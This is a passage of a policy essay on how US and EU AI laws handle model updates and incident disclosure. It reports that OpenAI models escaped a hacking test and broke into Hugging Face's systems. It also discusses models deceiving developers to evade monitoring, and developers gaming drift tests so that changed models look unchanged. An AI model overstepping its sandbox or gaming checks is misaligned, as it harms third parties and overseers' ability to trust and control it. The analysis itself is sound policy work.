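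New York's act and California's SB 53 apply mainly to the original developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that SB 53 also binds only model developers. A host can therefore change what customers receive, by compressing a model or adding a content filter, without having to report it under either act.

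### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring tools, and for general-purpose models. The provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must assess it again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

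A provider can avoid repeated assessments by specifying planned changes in advance. Suppose the maker of a hospital triage tool submits documents for its first assessment that describe monthly retraining and limit how much the tool's performance may change. Retraining within those limits would not be a substantial modification requiring a new assessment, but offering the tool to insurers for pricing policies would be. Retraining within the limits can still matter to doctors, and Ferrario and Hatherley proposed threshold-based disclosure for such changes.

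Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until December 2027 or later. The duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers of those models in August 2026.

For general-purpose models, the Commission has published a guideline based on computing power. If a company modifies another company's model using more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, it becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's duties. This helps settle who is responsible after a large modification, and a company can work out the answer before it begins. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the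 guideline mainly covers fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the rest of a deployed system.

The Code of Practice deals more directly with a provider's updates to its own model. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a provider can sign it to show that it complies with the Act. In its framework for carrying out its update duties, OpenAI says it will revise a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the systemic risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new integration that increases the risk, and a serious incident.

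OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Post-training can therefore trigger a new report however little computing power it uses, but only if it affects the large-scale risks that the Code covers.

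The Code requires less public disclosure than SB 53. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while California requires large developers to publish theirs. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. If California had agreed, those who signed the Code would have followed its update duty, which is clearer than SB 53's "substantially modified" standard, but Californians might have had fewer documents to read.

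### Change plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without filing new applications. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the plan's two main parts as a list of expected changes and a protocol for making them while keeping the device safe and effective. The FDA also expects an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, and the maker must monitor how the device performs in real use.

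The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for strokes on brain scans might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, but not extend its use to children or have it recommend treatment. After each retraining, the maker would test the new version on 2,000 scans never used for training. The new version would have to find at least 90% of the strokes overall, in each age group, and for each type of scanner. If it failed any of these tests, the hospital would keep the old version.

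With such a plan, the maker and the regulator agree on what to measure before either knows the result, so the maker can't pick a flattering measurement afterwards. But a version that falls short can still pass if the tests are too small. Suppose the 2,000 scans include 40 strokes in patients over 75, and the program must find at least 36 of them to pass for that age group. A version that would find only 85% in the long run still has about a 26% chance of passing by luck.

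A chatbot would be much harder to cover than the stroke program, which has only one task and gives a result that doctors can usually check later. A chatbot's provider could still write a plan for a few important behaviours, such as warning about drug interactions or refusing to help with weapons, and commit to withholding any update that fails on one of them.

### One small update under each set of rules

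The hypothetical update described earlier made an assistant more concise and accidentally removed its warnings about drug interactions. Suppose the original model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the update took 10²². The update used 0.005% as much computation as the original training, but it changed the length and content of millions of answers.

| Rule | What decides the matter | Likely result |
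|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Whether the developer's own test counts the model as substantially modified | Probably no new report |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Whether the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | No reassessment of a general chatbot, but possibly of a medical product built on it |
| EU one-third guideline | Whether another company used more than a third of the original computing power | Doesn't apply, since the provider changed its own model |
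| EU Code of Practice | Whether the change undermined the case for accepting systemic risks | Probably no new report |
| FDA change plan | Whether an approved plan covers the change | Doesn't apply to a general chatbot |

Even if another company had made the update, reaching the one-third threshold would have taken almost 7,000 times as much computing power. Raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the amount of computing power used in training doesn't show which behaviour has changed.

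The developer might decide that the model was substantially modified and publish a report under SB 53. The report would include the new version's release date, languages and intended uses, and the company's conclusions about catastrophic risks. It wouldn't have to cover drug warnings or compare the new version with the old one.

The result would be different if an equally small update made the model willing to help people produce a biological weapon. That would undermine the basis for accepting the model's risks under the Code, and any sensible test of substantial modification would cover it. SB 53, RAISE and the Code address rare disasters, and legislators can reasonably leave other harms to medical, consumer and product law. But medical, consumer and product law may not give outsiders advance notice of a change. A hospital using the assistant would have to find the missing warnings itself,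 or keep using a fixed snapshot of the old version until it had tested the new one.

The same gap would probably have exempted the GPT-4o update from disclosure. The closest category in OpenAI's current framework is harmful manipulation, which covers uses such as influence campaigns and election interference. Excessive flattery, the problem with the update, doesn't clearly fit that category, and OpenAI calls its approach to the category exploratory.

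### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so broken a framework that SB 53 required it to follow.

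OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the report released with the model. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures and expert judgement.

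The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

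The argument is partly about whether OpenAI clarified its rule or changed it. If the safeguards had always depended on both conditions, OpenAI had written the rule badly but followed it. If high cyber risk alone was enough to require them, the clarification materially changed the framework, and OpenAI had to publish a revised version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 has an exception for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not for breaking a framework.

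The framework OpenAI published in May would make a similar complaint harder because it promises "appropriate" measures instead of setting a specific rule linking cyber risk to safeguards against deception or sabotage. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, but OpenAI now designates the newer document as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic already had one framework for legal compliance and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy that it calls voluntary. Companies may be more willing to set ambitious goals in a document that doesn't expose them to fines, but the public then has less power to hold them to those goals.

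### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and data, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to KQED, one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and at least one other was unreleased. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to the test.

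KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, because the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. That description is roughly right for three of the act's four types of critical safety incident. The fourth type requires no injury and covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

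That type excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not have applied. But breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception. The claim that the event fell outside the law is therefore plausible but less certain than it sounds. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the event, the report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services and been exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

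Officials outside California turned to older laws. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked the company to preserve its records of the intrusion, the unreleased model, earlier incidents and any internal warnings. They also told it to stop running hacking evaluations of this type until it could show that it could run them safely. If the case reaches court, those records could reveal more than SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish.

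Hugging Face's chief executive called on the same day for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the act, and that California's legislative session had only days left.

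Some people suspected OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the extra costs could protect established companies from newer rivals, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. The concern about newer rivals is weaker while SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would grow if California extended those duties to smaller companies. Whatever its motive, OpenAI's proposal would fix a gap in the law, because training can change a model's behaviour long before release, and SB 53 requires no public report until a third party gets the model.

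### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. They set no fixed thresholds, and any numbers they give are only examples.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
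| Drift | A measurable shift in the answers to a large set of fixed prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing power per answer | Log the change publicly within a set period |

The component trigger would cover several of the cases described earlier. xAI would have had to log its changes to Grok's instructions, and Anthropic would have had to log its reduction in Claude Code's reasoning effort. If GPT-5.4 Pro was the Thinking model with more computing power, that difference would count too. Providers would have to log these changes whether or not they considered them important.

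The GPT-4o update changed the weights, which are not on the list of components, so only one of the other two triggers could have caught it. The drift trigger could have done so if the fixed prompts included ordinary personal conversations. The shorter answers in the invented update would probably set off the same trigger, but the provider might record only the change in length. It would be sensible to add weights to the list, so that every trained update at least gets a dated entry.

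The main objection, which Abraham and Bucknall accept, is that developers would optimise for the tests. A provider could train a new model to repeat the old model's answers to the fixed prompts while its other answers changed. It could also do something similar without meaning to cheat. Suppose a team trains ten candidate models, each with an independent 20% chance of staying just below the drift threshold. There is an 89% chance that at least one will do so (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A team facing a deadline might well release that one, even if it differs from the old model as much as the others do on everything the prompts don't cover.

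Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret questions, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Changing the questions makes this year's drift score harder to compare with last year's, and keeping them secret prevents the public from judging their quality. A mixture of public and secret questions would help with both drawbacks. The component trigger is harder to game because it depends on whether the provider changed something, not on a score, but outsiders would still need a way to catch changes that a provider failed to log.

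Someone also has to decide which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. Abraham and Bucknall leave those choices open and expect providers to resist the extra cost and exposure to audits. They point out that aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules for changes, so a fast-moving industry can work under such rules.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals before the US Congress as of 4 December, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

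- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms to third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

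These bills would go well beyond the voluntary White House accord, but requiring approval before release raises the same question as SB 53 about whether an updated model counts as a new one. If every update needed approval, a provider that makes dozens a year could wait weeks to fix a known fault. If only new models needed it, a company could get a model approved and then change it through post-training. Evaluators working inside a company could at least see updates before customers did.

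Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would require developers to publish a system card when they deploy a model and update it if the model is "substantially modified", a term the company did not define.
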